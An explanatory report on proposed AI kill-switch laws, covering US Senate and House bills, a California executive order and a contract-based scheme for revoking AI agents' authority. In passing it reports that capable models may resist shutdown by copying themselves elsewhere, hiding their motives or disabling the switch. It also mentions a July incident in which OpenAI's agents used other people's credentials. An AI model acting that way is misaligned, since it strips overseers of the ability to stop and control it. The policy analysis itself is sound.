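On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. The bill could still go through the slower ordinary procedure, but its prospects there were poor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills before Congress, including Kennedy's, and none had a timetable for a vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had almost lost its chance to act before the November elections.

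California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September, two days after Paul's objection. Its announcement, which Feldgoise and colleagues cite, presents the order as a way to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. An executive order normally directs a state's own agencies and cannot by itself impose new duties on private companies, so it differs in kind from the two bills. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that California also sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. That case may do more than the order to settle what a company must do when it receives a warning like the one in June.

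On 12 November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described mandatory kill switches as a proposal from policymakers. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### For and against a power to order shutdowns

Supporters of the House bill argue that no current law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down. Lieu also wants the government to have clear authority, and cites a case from June 2026. After learning of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lieu's office calls this an awkward use of an export law.

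The restriction applied only to foreign nationals. But Anthropic, quoted by Roll Call, "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The case shows why a purpose-made kill-switch law might be better, but an order under such a law could still cut off all users if the company can't tell which ones it covers. The House bill might not have applied in this case, because a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards is not clearly a covered incident.

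Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As described, the poll measured support for having a switch, not for letting the government order its use. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can reliably stop their agents will release products faster and win more customers. If he is right, companies have a reason to build the switch even if no law requires it, though perhaps not to let anyone else order its use.

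Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could apply to AI throughout the economy, including search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected it as a further delay. The objection is weaker against the House bill, whose thresholds exclude most developers, but a hospital could still depend on a model from a company the bill covers. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises a similar concern about business continuity. The House bill directs CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. Users would hear about an order, but possibly only after the system was off.

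Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says the switch may not always work, because capable models can try to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch. The bill treats such resistance as a covered incident, so the Secretary can order a shutdown, but this doesn't make the shutdown more likely to succeed.

The House bill risks abuse and error by leaving so much to one official. The Secretary decides whether an incident has occurred, issues the order and rules on the first appeal, and can reject that appeal by not answering it. The system may be off for a week before the company gets a reply. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company, or to silence a service before an election, would need only a plausible claim that a model had pursued an unintended goal. The Secretary could also make an honest mistake, since the order may have to rest on early and confusing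 evidence. OpenAI's own responders misjudged such evidence in June.

As safeguards, the bill requires the Secretary to consult two other officials and report to Congress, and it lets the company go to court. But the report has no deadline, and the bill exempts the company's nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might find it hard to judge whether an order was justified. The bill also provides no compensation for a company or its customers if an order turns out to be wrong. Nor does it set an expiry date for orders. A fixed date, unless extended by a court, would limit the harm from a bad order.

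### Revocation agreed in advance

Blycha and colleagues propose settling most of these questions by contract before anything goes wrong. In their design, a legal registry links each agent to a person or company responsible for it. Contracts with the agent's business partners state what the agent may do and what will end its authority, in ordinary language paired with clauses that software can apply.

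For the payment agent it might work like this:

1. The firm and the payment service agree that the agent loses its authority if it breaches the contract, if the firm says so, or if a court or regulator with binding power orders it.
2. One of these events occurs, and any notice period or time to correct the breach runs out.
3. The firm's control system revokes the agent's credential, along with every credential derived from it for helper agents.
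4. The payment service receives the revocation and refuses the agent's next instruction. If the revocation doesn't arrive, the service stops accepting the credential when it expires.
5. The system records when the agent's legal authority ended and when it actually stopped, and the contract says who pays for any loss in between.

The technical parts resemble the signed notices and expiring permissions described earlier. The contract adds an agreement on who may order a stop. The payment service has already accepted a list of people and events that can trigger one, so it doesn't have to judge whether an unfamiliar official has the power to give the order.

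The proposal also deals with a legal version of the late effect. In common-law countries, an agent's principal, the person or firm it acts for, can sometimes be bound by what the agent does after its authority is withdrawn. Suppose a firm revokes its agent's authority at 10:00, and at 10:01 the agent orders £500 of paper from a supplier that has dealt with it for months and has not heard about the revocation. The firm may still have to pay, because it had led the supplier to believe that the agent could act for it. Under the proposal, the supplier can agree by contract to be treated as having notice from the moment the system records the revocation. For people who haven't signed such a contract, the legal effect of an entry in the registry would depend on legislation.

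The contract's notice periods could delay a shutdown in an emergency. They protect a business partner from losing an important service without warning, but an agent that is sending money to fraudsters should not get several days to correct its behaviour. The parties can agree that some events allow a shutdown without notice, or that the agent keeps a narrower set of permissions while they settle a dispute, but they can only write suitable clauses for emergencies they foresee.

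| | AI Kill Switch Act | Revocation by contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Whoever the contract names |
| When | After a covered incident | After an event the parties have agreed on |
| What stops | The AI system, or some users' access to it | The agent's authority to deal with parties to the contract |
| How the receiver checks the order | The bill sets no method | Against signed records |
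| Who pays for a mistaken stop | The bill provides no compensation | Whoever the contract says |

The two could work together, since a binding government order can be one of the triggers for revocation. A contract could not replace the law in a case like the July incident, because Hugging Face had no agreement with OpenAI's agents, which were using other people's credentials. Blycha and colleagues accept that their system cannot stop someone from running an unregistered copy of an agent on their own hardware. Businesses in the scheme could only refuse to deal with it. The design is also untested. The paper lists empirical validation among the open questions and leaves the detailed message formats to future work on standards.
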